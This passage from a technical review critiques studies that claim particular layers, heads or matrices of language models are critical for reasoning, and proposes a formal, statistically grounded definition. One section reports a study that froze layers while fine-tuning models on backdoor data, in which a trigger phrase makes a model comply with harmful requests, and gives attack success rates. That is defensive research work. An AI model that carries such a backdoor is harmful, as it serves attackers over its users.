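In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by the circuits of all six tasks were whole MLPs. Every layer contains a whole MLP, so layers probably tend to be general-purpose too. Addition may be an exception, because ablating the heads and MLPs found only in the addition circuit removed 95 percent of the accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks. This fits the suggestion that some "reasoning-critical" layers are critical for arithmetic rather than reasoning.

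Several studies have found specialised parts that are much smaller than a layer:

- *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) removed two directions from the hidden state at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on if-then reasoning fell to about chance, while MMLU, working memory and multiplication were largely unaffected.
- *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) removed a small set of features, which are patterns of activity that a separate network extracts from the model. GSM8K accuracy fell from 35.8 to 24.2 percent. Logic and science questions hardly changed, and removing random sets of the same size had about no effect.
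- Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, selected weights that matter for mathematics and discarded those that also matter for general language. Deleting the rest destroyed the model's ability in mathematics without much effect on its general language ability.

The feature study describes its feature set as necessary for arithmetic in the models it tested, and doesn't claim to have found a universal reasoning circuit. Multiplication survived in the logic result, so logic and arithmetic may depend on different parts of a model. A ranking based on GSM8K would not show that difference.

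These results are compatible with the layers being general-purpose. A layer can contain a few specialised directions alongside much that every task needs, and removing the layer removes both.

### What a layer-level test would need

Mishra's findings matter more for some layer studies than for others. Yuan and colleagues, who contrasted MATH with BookCorpus, don't report which tokens they scored or how many examples they used, so readers can't judge what the scores measure or whether they are repeatable. Nepal and colleagues' contrast between mathematics and trivia is more reliable, because their largest accuracy drops are far too big to be noise. But if removing a layer lowers accuracy by 5 points in mathematics and 2 in trivia, the 3-point difference depends on four accuracy figures. With 1,000 questions per test, its standard error could be as high as 3.2 points, though using the same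 questions before and after removal should reduce this.

Even a large, repeatable difference might only show that mathematical performance is fragile. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* removed whole groups of components from two models. GSM8K accuracy fell to zero in nearly every case, while scores on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, mostly fell by less than 6 percent. If almost any damage greatly lowers mathematics scores but has little effect on TruthfulQA scores, comparing the two can make any layer look specific to mathematics.

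One head can also determine how important a whole layer seems. In a preliminary test, Mishra ablated the top-scoring head of the distilled 1.5B model, and GSM8K accuracy fell from 60.4 to 2.6 percent. In the distilled 7B model, ablating a randomly chosen early head lowered accuracy by 45 points. Mishra draws no conclusion from this, having tested only three random heads per model without checking whether the models could still write coherent text.

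A layer-level version of the study could ablate each layer on several separate samples of problems, recording both the loss on the working and the accuracy of the written answers. It would repeat this on control tasks whose answers are as long and as easily disrupted as the mathematics answers. Rank correlations between samples would show whether the layers keep the same order of importance. Two unrelated rankings of 28 layers have about a one in twenty chance of a correlation above 0.38 or below -0.38, so a weak correlation would be little evidence that the order repeats.

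The researchers should also choose the candidate layers on one sample and measure the damage on another. Otherwise, some layers will rank highest because of chance errors in their scores. The researchers could then compute Li and Subramani's specificity gap for layers, comparing those chosen for mathematics with those chosen for each control task.

Ablation alone doesn't show whether a layer passes on information about the particular problem or something that every problem needs. *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) separates these roles by comparing the effect of setting a component's output to zero with the effect of replacing it with the output from a different prompt. When GPT-2 small recalled facts, the first layer's MLP ranked ninth of 24 components in importance under zeroing and first under replacement.

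The same comparison could test layer 23 of Qwen-2.5-7B. If zeroing the layer ruins a calculation but inserting its output from a different calculation does little harm, the layer probably supplies something general. If the inserted output changes the answer, the layer more likely carries information about the problem's numbers or steps.

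## Testing a ranking by training, freezing or swapping the chosen layers

Researchers can also check a ranking by training, freezing or removing the top-ranked layers. If those layers matter most, this should have a larger effect than doing the same to other layers. Two such tests discussed earlier had opposite results. Yuan and colleagues found that weighting a merge by importance scores didn't help, while Hinostroza and colleagues found that pruning by lost accuracy worked much better than pruning at random.

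### What a fair test needs

Suppose someone trains only the five top-ranked layers of a model, which then solves 80 percent of GSM8K. Any other five layers might have done as well, so they also need to try the same training on random sets of five. One random set isn't enough, because even if the ranking were worthless, the top-ranked set would have a 1 in 2 chance of beating it. The chance of beating all of 19 random sets would be only 1 in 20.

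Comparing the top-ranked layers with the five lowest-ranked ones is useful, but it can't replace the comparison with random sets. If the top-ranked layers give 80 percent, random ones 79 and the lowest-ranked ones 65, the ranking helps someone avoid bad layers but not find good ones.

The sets should also have similar numbers of trainable weights and lie at similar depths. A change in layer 5 affects the input to every later layer, while a change in the last layer affects only the output, so two sets can differ in their effects just because one comes earlier.

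Finally, the test needs tasks other than the one used for training. Other mathematics problems would show whether the model learned anything beyond the style of GSM8K answers. A control task would show whether the same layers are good to train for any purpose.

### Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning

In *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, Shao, Wang and Fang (2026) propose that a model's early "conceptualization" layers turn text into an abstract form, its middle "reasoning" layers work out the answer, and its final "textualization" layers turn the answer back into words. They divide the reasoning layers into active ones and idle ones, which add little. Their method finds the group of layers that matters most for a task and trains only those.

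To find where reasoning begins, they give the model the same questions in two languages and measure the cosine similarity gₖ between the two hidden states at each layer k. The similarity rises as the model moves away from the wording. They place the boundary at the first change of sign in

Δ²gₖ = gₖ₊₁ − 2gₖ + gₖ₋₁

which is where a speeding-up rise starts to slow down. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on a set of logic puzzles called ProofWriter, the similarities begin 0.582, 0.640, 0.745, 0.772. The first two values of Δ²g are +0.047 and −0.078, so the reasoning layers start at layer 2, counting from 0.

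Idle layers are those whose hidden states have a cosine similarity above 0.94 with their neighbours'. Textualization starts where this similarity falls back below 0.94. In Qwen2-7B-Instruct the similarity never exceeds 0.94 on GSM8K, so the model has no idle layers and the rule doesn't determine where textualization starts. Shao and colleagues set the start at layer 26, which divides the 28 layers into 3 conceptualization layers, 23 active reasoning layers and 2 textualization layers.

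This procedure labels a layer "active reasoning" based on its position on two similarity curves, without measuring reasoning. One of those curves uses much the same measure that Hinostroza and colleagues found to be a poor predictor of lost accuracy.

Shao and colleagues use quantization to find the most important group. Quantization stores weights with fewer bits (here 4 instead of 16), which adds small rounding errors. They quantize only one group in the drop test and everything except that group in the recovery test. Neither test involves training. The table gives the results for Qwen2 on 1,000 GSM8K training problems, averaged over eight runs and sorted by the number of quantized layers.

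| Test | Group | Layers quantized | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | Textualization | 2 | 84.03 |
| Drop | Conceptualization | 3 | 84.16 |
| Recovery | Active reasoning | 5 | 84.39 |
| Drop | Active reasoning | 23 | 82.79 |
| Recovery | Conceptualization | 25 | 81.91 |
| Recovery | Textualization | 26 | 82.39 |

An appendix mistakenly describes the 84.39 percent as the result of fine-tuning only the active reasoning layers. The figure comes from the recovery test.

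Shao and colleagues conclude that the active reasoning layers are the critical ones, since quantizing them lowers accuracy the most and sparing them preserves it best. But this group contains 23 of the 28 layers. Accuracy is about 84 percent whenever 2 to 5 layers are quantized and about 82 percent whenever 23 to 26 are, regardless of which layers are chosen.

When the two tests disagree, the study picks the group with the largest recovery accuracy minus drop accuracy. Suppose that every layer is equally important and quantizing any one of them costs c points. If the intact model scores A and has n layers, a group of s layers gets

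[A − c(n − s)] − [A − cs] = c(2s − n)

so the largest group always wins. With c = 0.09, this formula predicts 1.62 for the active reasoning layers, −1.98 for conceptualization and −2.16 for textualization. The actual values are 1.60, −2.25 and −1.64. The test therefore gives no reason to think that an active reasoning layer matters more than any other layer in Qwen2.

The actual training used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. These are the GSM8K results (accuracy in percent):

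| Layers trained | Qwen2: number | Qwen2: accuracy | Llama-3: number | Llama-3: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 78.9 | 0 | 50.0 |
| Conceptualization | 3 | 75.3 | 2 | 74.0 |
| Active reasoning | 23 | 75.8 | 20 | 67.9 |
| Idle reasoning | – | – | 8 | 65.2 |
| Textualization | 2 | 72.3 | 2 | 56.5 |
| All | 28 | 74.5 | 32 | 67.8 |

Every version of the training made Qwen2 worse, and training 3 conceptualization layers worked about as well as training 23 active reasoning layers. In Llama-3, training the two conceptualization layers gave a score 17.5 points higher than training the two textualization layers. Since both groups have the same number of layers, this gap is good evidence that it matters which layers are trained. But according to the study's theory, the conceptualization layers don't do the reasoning. Shao and colleagues suggest that Llama-3's main difficulty with mathematics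 is turning the problem into an abstract form. The advantage could also come from depth, since these are the first two layers and the change affects the input to every later layer.

Part of the gain in Llama-3 seems to come from training fewer weights. AdaLoRA, which spread the same number of trainable weights over all the layers, reached 72.4 percent. Training every layer in the usual way used 16 times as many trainable weights and reached 67.8 percent.

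The study also covers three sets of logic problems, on which training the active reasoning layers gave the best result of any group in both models. On ProofWriter, it brought Llama-3 to 57.7 percent, compared with 48.1 for the idle layers, 46.4 for the textualization layers and 37.3 for the conceptualization layers. These groups had 18, 10, 2 and 2 layers, respectively.

In all eight pairings of the two models and four datasets, the group chosen by the quantization tests was the best one to train. In seven of them it was also the largest group. Training a random block of the same size would have shown whether the choice of layers mattered, but the study has no such control. It also tests each trained model only on the kind of problem it was trained on.

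### Training or freezing five layers

Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, compared equal-sized sets of layers. They define a critical layer as one where fine-tuning makes its most important changes. To find these layers, they fine-tune a model, restore a few neighbouring layers to their original weights, and measure how much the loss rises.

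They then try to predict the critical layers before any fine-tuning, using centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA compares how two layers arrange the same batch of inputs relative to one another, and equals 1 if the arrangements match. If a layer has low average CKA to its neighbours, the arrangement is changing quickly there. In five chat models and on five datasets, the rank correlation between a layer's CKA and the rise in loss was between −0.51 and −0.97. In the base version of Llama 2 7B, it was close to zero or weak. Both scores use windows of neighbouring layers, which makes their curves smooth, and smooth curves are more likely to correlate strongly by chance.

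The critical layers were much the same for every dataset, including GSM8K, yes/no questions and general instructions, with average rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.87 between datasets. Liu and colleagues present this as an advantage, because engineers can identify the layers without knowing the task. The overlap also means these layers are not specific to reasoning.

To test the ranking, they trained either the five layers with the lowest CKA or the five with the highest in Llama 2 7B Chat. Training the lowest-CKA layers reduced the test loss faster, almost as fast as training the whole model. The comparison covers at most the first 50 training steps, so it shows more about training speed than final quality.

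They also froze each set of five layers while training models on examples with a backdoor, a trigger phrase that makes the model comply with harmful requests. The table shows the attack's success rate in percent, as judged by GPT-4.

| Layers frozen | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 2 13B Chat | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0 | 22.0 | 74.3 |
| Five non-critical | 17.7 | 12.7 | 51.7 |
| Five critical | 9.0 | 2.2 | 42.7 |

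Freezing the critical layers worked best in all three models. Freezing the non-critical layers still halved the success rate in Llama 2 7B Chat, a reduction about two thirds as large as the one from freezing the critical layers, so Liu and colleagues are wrong to call it ineffective. Without random sets of layers for comparison, it's unclear whether the critical layers are unusually good to freeze or the non-critical ones unusually bad. The two sets probably also differ in depth, since the arrangement in Llama 2 7B Chat changes most between layers 8 and 14 and hardly at all after layer 15.

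A ranking can also be used to divide a budget among all the layers. *LayerIF* (Askari, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) scores layers with influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a validation example would change if a given training example counted slightly more. It computes each layer's score from that layer's gradients. Unlike CKA scores, these differ between tasks for the same model. Askari and colleagues used them to decide how many small trainable modules to give each layer and how heavily to prune it, and reported consistent gains in both uses.

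These gains support using the scores to allocate a budget, but they are weaker evidence about what each layer does. The scores are meant to measure how well trained a layer is for a task, and a badly trained layer may still be essential to that task. *LayerIF* also lists two limitations: influence functions assume a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, which language models may not have, and the scores can be misleading if the chosen examples don't represent the full data.

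### Teaching a model false arithmetic

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Hidden Reasoning Process of Large Language Models by Misleading Them*, trained models on arithmetic expressions that follow a false rule, such as adding 3 to every sum, so that 4 + 6 = 13. They then tested the models on word problems, such as one about a farmer with 4 cows who buys 6 more. This training included no word problems, but the models often applied the false rule to them, which they would not have done if they had only memorised the expressions.

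To find the layers responsible, Chen and colleagues repeated the training on Phi-3-4B with the first or last k of its 32 layers frozen. As they froze more of the early layers, accuracy under the false rule fell on both expressions and word problems, and the two differed by at most 15 points. When they froze the late layers instead, accuracy hardly changed on expressions but fell steeply on word problems, and the gap reached 80 points with 27 layers frozen. They conclude that the deep layers in particular are responsible for applying rules and integrating the reasoning.

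This test is better than most because freezing the first 27 layers and freezing the last 27 both leave five layers to train. It shows that training late layers helps the false rule carry over to word problems, but not that those layers do the addition.

If only early layers are trained, the model might learn to represent the 6 in "4 + 6 =" as a 9, and the later layers would add as usual. A word problem has no plus sign to trigger this change, so the model would still output 10. If only late layers are trained, they might learn to add 3 to the sum that the earlier layers compute, which works for both formats. In both cases, the frozen layers do the addition. The experiment may therefore show the depth at which expressions and word problems take a common form, rather than where the model calculates.

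### Swapping one matrix between models

Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, look for reasoning in one type of matrix, the output projection, instead of in particular layers. Every layer has an output projection, which combines the results of the attention heads. They compared base models with the reasoning models made from them, and in most pairs the output projection changed more than any other matrix. They propose that it is the most important component for reasoning, which would mean that reasoning is spread over the whole depth of the network.

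One test transfers parts of the distilled reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B into its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with no further training. The test set is the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

| Parts transferred | Problems solved | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2 | 2,421 |
| Output projections | 6 | 5,418 |
| Other attention matrices | 0 | 2,058 |
| MLPs | 0 | 15,532 |
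| Everything (reasoning model) | 7 | 11,892 |

Transferring the output projections into the base model seems to give it most of the reasoning model's advantage, but the merged model solved only four more problems than the base model. Even if it kept both of the base model's correct answers, four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. At 7 billion parameters, the transfer made answers longer but brought no notable improvement.

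The failures are also hard to interpret. With the transferred MLPs, the model repeated the same few words. Those MLPs had been trained alongside different attention matrices, so the failure may only mean that they don't work with the base model's attention matrices. It doesn't show that MLPs are unimportant for reasoning.

Shao and Wu trained selected parts of a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 1,000 worked solutions. The last three columns of the table show accuracy in percent. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

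| Parts trained | Weights trained (billions) | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.7 | 83.6 | 48.5 |
| Input and output embeddings | 1.5 | 20.0 | 75.6 | 44.4 |
| Embeddings and output projections | 3.2 | 36.7 | 89.0 | 52.0 |
| Embeddings and all attention matrices | 5.6 | 30.0 | 88.6 | 52.5 |
| Everything | 32.8 | 36.7 | 90.6 | 59.1 |

Training the output projections was efficient, at least for mathematics. But every version that clearly improved the model included them, so the table can't show that they are better than other matrices. A fair comparison would require freezing them and training a similar number of weights elsewhere, for example in the MLPs.

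They also zeroed the output projections in some layers of Qwen2.5-32B and found that the model could still hold a sensible conversation. They suggest that output projections handle reasoning while the other parts handle conversation. Supporting this would require showing that mathematics fails under the same treatment, but they report this test only for conversation.

### Removing heads from the top, from the bottom and at random

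Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) report the fullest set of comparisons in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*. To rank attention heads, they record the size of each head's output at every step while a model solves ten GSM8K problems. For each pair of heads, they estimate how much information about the next step is available only from both heads together (composition) and how much each head carries separately (preservation). A head's score is its average composition minus its average preservation.

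Removing progressively more heads from Gemma3-12B-IT reduced its GSM8K accuracy most when the top-ranked heads were removed first, less when the order was random, and least when the lowest-ranked heads were removed first. The ranking doesn't use the model's accuracy, so the method doesn't guarantee this result.

The test still lacks a control task, and it doesn't separate a head's rank from its layer. The top-ranked heads are concentrated in the middle layers and the lowest-ranked ones are more common in the outer layers, while the random heads come from all layers except the first and last, which the study excludes. The result could therefore mean that heads in the middle layers matter more for any long answer. Comparing each head with random heads from the same layer, on GSM8K and on a long task without reasoning, would address both problems.

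Zhang and colleagues have separate evidence that the middle layers handle something abstract. They wrote sequences that follow the same pattern in two unrelated vocabularies, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". They trained a simple classifier on one vocabulary to identify the pattern from what a single layer adds to the residual stream, then tested it on the other. It did best in the middle layers, where the identity of the visible word was harder to recover. This gives "abstract" a meaning that doesn't depend on a ranking. But the classifier only shows that the information is present, not that the model uses it to solve GSM8K problems.

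### Does reasoning happen where training helps?

Even a test with every control could show that training certain layers helps without showing that those layers do the reasoning. For example, a model might add correctly but always write an answer that is 1 too low because of a fault in its last layer. Training the last layer could correct every answer, but so could training an earlier layer to make every sum 1 too high. Neither result would show where the model adds. And if a layer already adds perfectly, training it on more sums will achieve nothing, however important it is.

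In Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning, Shao and colleagues compare a model to a plant whose growth is limited by its scarcest nutrient, which implies that the weakest stage is the one to train. But their drop test is meant to find the layers that the model relies on most, and those layers may already work well.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the link between location and intervention directly, using facts instead of reasoning. To locate a fact, they used causal tracing. In one example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" and gives it a probability of 92 percent. Adding noise to the name "Space Needle" cuts this to 0.1 percent. The researcher then restores the original values in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability comes back:

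tracing effect = (p restored − p noised) / (p original − p noised)

A value near 1 suggests that those layers carry the fact. Hase and colleagues measured this for 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They then edited each fact at several different layers with ROME, a method that changes one MLP matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer.

The tracing effect hardly predicted whether an edit would succeed, though it should have if editing worked best where the fact was stored. Its correlation with edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual place to edit, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

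These two figures exaggerate the case a little, because ROME averaged over 96 percent success at every layer except the last, which left very little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held when success varied more. Hase and colleagues tried three other editing methods and several other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

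They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, that some of them do, and that an edit elsewhere can override what is stored. They don't reject causal tracing, but argue that it is for finding where the model carries information, which is a separate question from where a change works best. Their experiments cover short factual sentences, so applying the warning to long mathematical solutions is an extrapolation. But the logic is the same, and a solution with many steps offers more places to intervene.

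*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) returned to the question, using truthfulness. It searched for the best possible edit at each location, so that a poor edit couldn't hide a good location. Edits to 16 attention heads were weak evidence that truthfulness was located there. Since 16 heads might give an edit too much freedom, the study then edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of these edits worked just as well, although a classifier could not read truthfulness accurately from any of those five heads. A researcher who picked one head by a method no better than random selection would have had about a one in five chance of seeing the choice confirmed.

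## Where the rankings disagree and what a formal definition would need

The table compares the main rankings from the earlier sections. The last column gives the most useful check on each one.

| Study | Model | Score | Dataset | Scoring target | Layers called critical | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | Gradient times weight | MATH | Not reported | Early and late | Weighting a merge by the scores didn't help |
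| Nepal and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B | Zeroing | GSM8K, MATH500 | Written answers | 23 | Smaller drops on TriviaQA |
| Nepal and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Zeroing | GSM8K, MATH500 | Written answers | 15 and 18 | Smaller drops on TriviaQA |
| *When Shallow Wins* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Noise | 50 mathematics problems | Accuracy | 6–9 and 13 | A second measure pointed to 20–28 |
| *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* | Qwen3-8B | Removal | GSM8K | Written answers | 6, 23 and 35 | No control task with written answers |
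| Hinostroza and colleagues | OLMo | Accuracy lost | Ten datasets | Chosen option or last token | 8 and 16 | Pruning LLaMA-3-8B by this score beat random choice |
| Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi | LLaMA3-8B | Shapley value | Six question sets | Chosen option | 0 and 1 | Single removals agreed about the top parts |
| Zhang, Shen and colleagues | Gemma3-12B-IT | Information combined by pairs of heads | GSM8K | Head outputs during the solution | Middle | Removing top heads hurt more than removing random ones |
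| Shao and colleagues | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Quantization | GSM8K | Accuracy | 3–25 | Training layers 0–2 worked about as well |
| Chen and colleagues | Phi-3-4B | Freezing during training | False arithmetic | Answers to word problems | Deep | Freezing from either end |

The sharpest conflict is over the middle layers, which Yuan and colleagues call trivial for reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B loses most of its mathematical ability when layer 15 or 18, about halfway through the model, is removed. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes intermediate layers as pivotal in multi-step reasoning, with a decisive influence on the result. Zhang, Shen and colleagues found that skipping a middle layer disturbs what later layers add to the residual stream more than skipping an outer layer does. Either these studies measured different things or some of them are wrong.

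### Differences that the model or the score could explain

Some of the conflict depends on what counts as the middle. Layer 23 of Qwen-2.5-7B is the 24th of 28 layers, so its importance fits the late-layer pattern that Yuan and colleagues report, though they plotted importance only for Qwen models. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* also found the late layers most important in a Qwen model, although it treats its three regions as a "reference frame" without precise boundaries. The evidence for the middle layers comes mostly from other families. In TinyLlama, for example, *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* found the highest-scoring heads in layers 8 to 16 of 22. Perhaps the layers that matter most are later in Qwen models than in Llama models, where they are in the middle.

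A study of gradients makes this less likely. Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Adapt Matters*, scored the layers of three Llama models and Mistral-7B by their Fisher information, which here is an average squared gradient:

score = average of [∂ log p(answer | question) / ∂w]²

The score averages over all weights w in a layer and all examples. Unlike Yuan and colleagues' score, it doesn't multiply the gradient by the weight. In Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, the scores were generally high in the early layers, fell with depth, and rose again in the final layers.

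This is close to the pattern Yuan and colleagues found in Qwen, but it appears in the model family where removing middle layers does so much damage. The type of score therefore probably explains much of the conflict. A small change to an early layer's weights affects every layer after it, and a small change to the last layer's weights affects the output directly. A middle layer could do something essential and still tolerate small changes to its weights.

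Yuan and colleagues found much the same pattern in Llama for programming tasks as for mathematics, with high scores in the early and late layers. These high scores may therefore have little to do with mathematical reasoning in particular.

### Do different scores agree about one model?

Pang and colleagues come closest to answering this for whole layers. They also measured the cosine similarity between each layer's input and output, and compared the two rankings. The rank correlation was between −0.76 and −0.91 in all four models, on both mathematics and code. It is negative because layers that turn the state more, and so have lower similarity, have higher Fisher scores. (The published p-values for Llama-3.2-1B seem to assume 32 layers, but the model has 16. The correct values are still below one in a thousand.)

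They also prove that, under certain assumptions,

Fisher score ≥ A × (1 − similarity)

But the evidence that the two scores agree is the measured correlation, not the theorem. A differs from layer to layer, so the inequality doesn't guarantee that both scores give the same order. If A is 10 for a layer with a similarity of 0.9, its Fisher score is at least 1. If A is 1 for a layer with a similarity of 0.5, the lower bound is only 0.5, although this layer turns the state much more.

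Two scores can agree with each other without either of them predicting what happens when someone removes the layer. In Mistral, Pang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and Fisher score on mathematics. Hinostroza and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.23 between the cosine score and the change in accuracy. If one quantity has correlations a and b with two others, the correlation between those two must lie in the range

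ab ± √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

Putting in 0.85 and 0.23 gives a range from about −0.3 to 0.7. The Fisher score could therefore be a fairly good guide to lost accuracy in Mistral, or it could be misleading. The calculation is rough because the two studies used different data and Hinostroza and colleagues left out the first two and last two layers.

Hinostroza and colleagues ran several scores on LLaMA-3-8B but compared the pruned models, not the rankings. When they removed a quarter of the model using each test's own training data, average accuracy was 52.4 percent with a gradient-based Taylor score, 54.9 with perplexity, 59.5 with cosine similarity and 67.5 with a score based on lost accuracy.

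They also pruned the model once using a mixture of data from all eight tests. With the Taylor score, which is based on gradients, accuracy on five of the tests, including science questions, everyday physics and MMLU, was identical to two decimal places whether the scores came from the mixture or from that test alone. The simplest explanation is that the same layers scored lowest every time. If so, this score barely depended on the task, at least for the lowest-ranked layers. That is a bad sign for using gradients to find layers that matter specifically for reasoning, although Yuan and colleagues did see a different curve on BookCorpus.

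*DepthKV* (2026) reports rank correlations between several properties of the hidden state and the damage from pruning each layer's stored information about earlier tokens, but it leaves the layers themselves in place. The dispute over the middle layers needs a simpler study that reports the rank correlation between layers' gradient scores and the damage from zeroing each layer, with both measured in the same model on the same mathematics problems.

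### Contradictions that remain

Two scores can rank layers differently and both be correct, because sensitivity to small weight changes and damage from removal are different properties. The scores conflict when researchers use them to say what a layer does. Yuan and colleagues say that the middle layers contribute little to complex reasoning, and they apply this explanation to both Llama 2 7B and Qwen. The removal results for Llama-3.1-8B are hard to reconcile with this explanation as a general claim about language models. Removal is the more direct evidence here, since it shows that the model can't solve the problems without those layers.

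*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* found different critical layers in its two GSM8K experiments on LLaMA-3.1-8B, and neither the model nor the score can explain the difference. The prompts differed, which might explain it, but Nepal and colleagues also used different prompts for different versions of this model, and their peaks stayed at the same layers. One of the two conflicting results may be unreliable.

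Shao and colleagues argue that no layer is the most important one in every scenario, because different tasks place different demands on a model. The disagreements in the table support this claim. If it is right, the statement "layer 23 is reasoning-critical" is incomplete unless it specifies the task.

### A candidate definition

A more complete definition would be that layer L is critical for task family T, under intervention I and metric M, if removing it lowers performance on T by at least d, and by at least e more than on any control task C. Both margins have to hold beyond sampling error.

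To compare tasks with different guessing rates, the cost can be the share of above-chance performance that the model loses, as in the score of Hinostroza and colleagues. Write loss(L, X) for this share on task X. The two conditions are then

loss(L, T) ≥ d

loss(L, T) − loss(L, C) ≥ e, for every control task C

Each part of the definition is there because some earlier result goes wrong without it.

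The task family T defines what "reasoning" covers. Removing layer 14 of OLMo did far more harm on MathInstruct than on CodeAlpaca, so a layer judged critical on one dataset may not be critical on another. If T includes both word problems and logic puzzles, a layer should have to meet the threshold on both. A layer that meets it only on word problems may be critical only for arithmetic.

The choice of intervention I matters because zeroing and adding noise picked out different layers in two closely related Qwen models. The metric M includes how answers are scored, and changing the scoring method changed which layers looked critical on the same MMLU questions.

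The threshold d ensures that a layer counts as critical because removing it causes a severe loss, not just because it ranks high. Without d, a model that loses at most 4 points from the removal of any layer would still have a "critical" layer. The choice of d can greatly change the result, as the counts from the blog post's test of Llama-3.1-8B showed.

Sampling error can decide whether a layer passes. Suppose that removing a layer lowers accuracy from 80 to 60 percent on 1,000 problems, and that d, expressed in points for simplicity, is 15. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the drop is 2 points, so the one-sided 95 percent lower bound is 16.7 points and the layer passes. With 100 problems, the bound falls to 9.6 and the layer fails. Testing all 28 layers of a model also gives 28 chances of a false positive. A standard correction lowers the 1,000-problem bound to 14.2,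 so the layer fails there too.

Failing the test doesn't make a layer trivial, because the experiment may have been too small to detect the layer's effect. *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026) handles this well by using one test for whether pruning significantly lowers accuracy and another for whether the drop is smaller than a fixed margin. For one image model, the first test found no significant drop at any level of pruning, but the second could confirm that the drop was within the margin only up to eight removals. A layer study could likewise have three verdicts: critical, shown not to be critical, and undecided. Calling a layer "reasoning-trivial" would then require evidence that it isn't critical, not just a failed test.

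The control tasks C and the margin e exclude layers that every task needs. Removing the first layer ruins both mathematics and ordinary text, so that layer fails the margin e. The control tasks must be about as fragile as the mathematics tasks. If C were only TruthfulQA, whose scores hardly moved when *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* removed whole groups of components, almost any layer could pass.

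The margin e also depends on the scale. Suppose that removing a layer lowers the mathematics score from 40 to 10 percent and the trivia score from 90 to 50. Trivia loses more points (40 against 30), but mathematics loses a larger share of its original score (75 percent against 44). The layer looks specific to trivia if the loss is measured in points and to mathematics if it is measured as a share, so a researcher has to choose the scale before seeing the results.

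With d at 0.5 and e at 0.25, layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama would probably pass. Zeroing them reduces the models' accuracy by 60 to 80 percent in mathematics and by at most 30 percent on TriviaQA. But they would pass only as "critical for GSM8K and MATH500 under zeroing, compared with TriviaQA", which is a much narrower claim than "reasoning-critical". Yuan and colleagues don't report the effect of removing the layers they identified, so the definition can't be applied to those layers.

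### Cases that the definition still gets wrong

Removing layers one at a time can miss redundant ones, because if two layers perform the same function, removing either doesn't reduce performance while the other is still there. Lawyers and philosophers have the same difficulty when two people each fire a fatal shot at the same victim. Neither shot was necessary for the death, but it would be odd to say that neither caused it.

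One repair is to call a layer critical if removing it lowers performance by at least d after up to k other layers have been removed, where removing any one of those other layers alone has little effect. With k = 1, a 32-layer model has 496 pairs to test, which is feasible. But k has to stay small, because a model with only a few layers left probably depends on all of them, so a large k would make almost all layers critical. Shapley values would also give redundant layers credit, but they don't distinguish redundant layers from layers that are useless without each other.

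The definition can also let in layers that the model needs only to produce coherent text. In the blog post's test, removing layer 31, the last in Llama-3.1-8B, ruined GSM8K accuracy but also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The model might still give correct one- or two-word trivia answers, especially if the marking accepts the right word anywhere in the response, and the layer would then pass both conditions. Adding a long copying task to C should rule it out. Another option is to exclude any layer whose removal more than doubles perplexity, which would remove layer 31 and keep layers 15 and 18.

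Both fixes have a drawback. A layer may keep text coherent and also do arithmetic, and removing it destroys everything at once, so no control task can reveal the arithmetic. The definition finds layers that matter more for reasoning than for other things, but it can miss layers that do some of the reasoning.

It also doesn't identify what a layer contributes. A layer that adds the same vector to every token could pass if later layers need that vector. Researchers in other fields have faced versions of these problems, and three of their tools would help.

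### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists try to infer how the mind is organised from what people can no longer do after brain damage. Some patients can repeat a list of digits but can't form lasting new memories. This suggests that short-term and long-term memory depend on different systems, but perhaps forming lasting memories is just harder, so any damage affects it first. Other patients have very poor memory for digits but normal long-term learning. Difficulty alone can't explain both patterns, which together are called a double dissociation.

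For layers, it would take two layers, A and B, in the same model:

loss(A, mathematics) > loss(B, mathematics)

loss(B, trivia) > loss(A, trivia)

Each line compares two layers on one task, which avoids having to decide how many points of trivia are worth a point of mathematics. The fragility of mathematics can't explain the result, because it would affect both layers.

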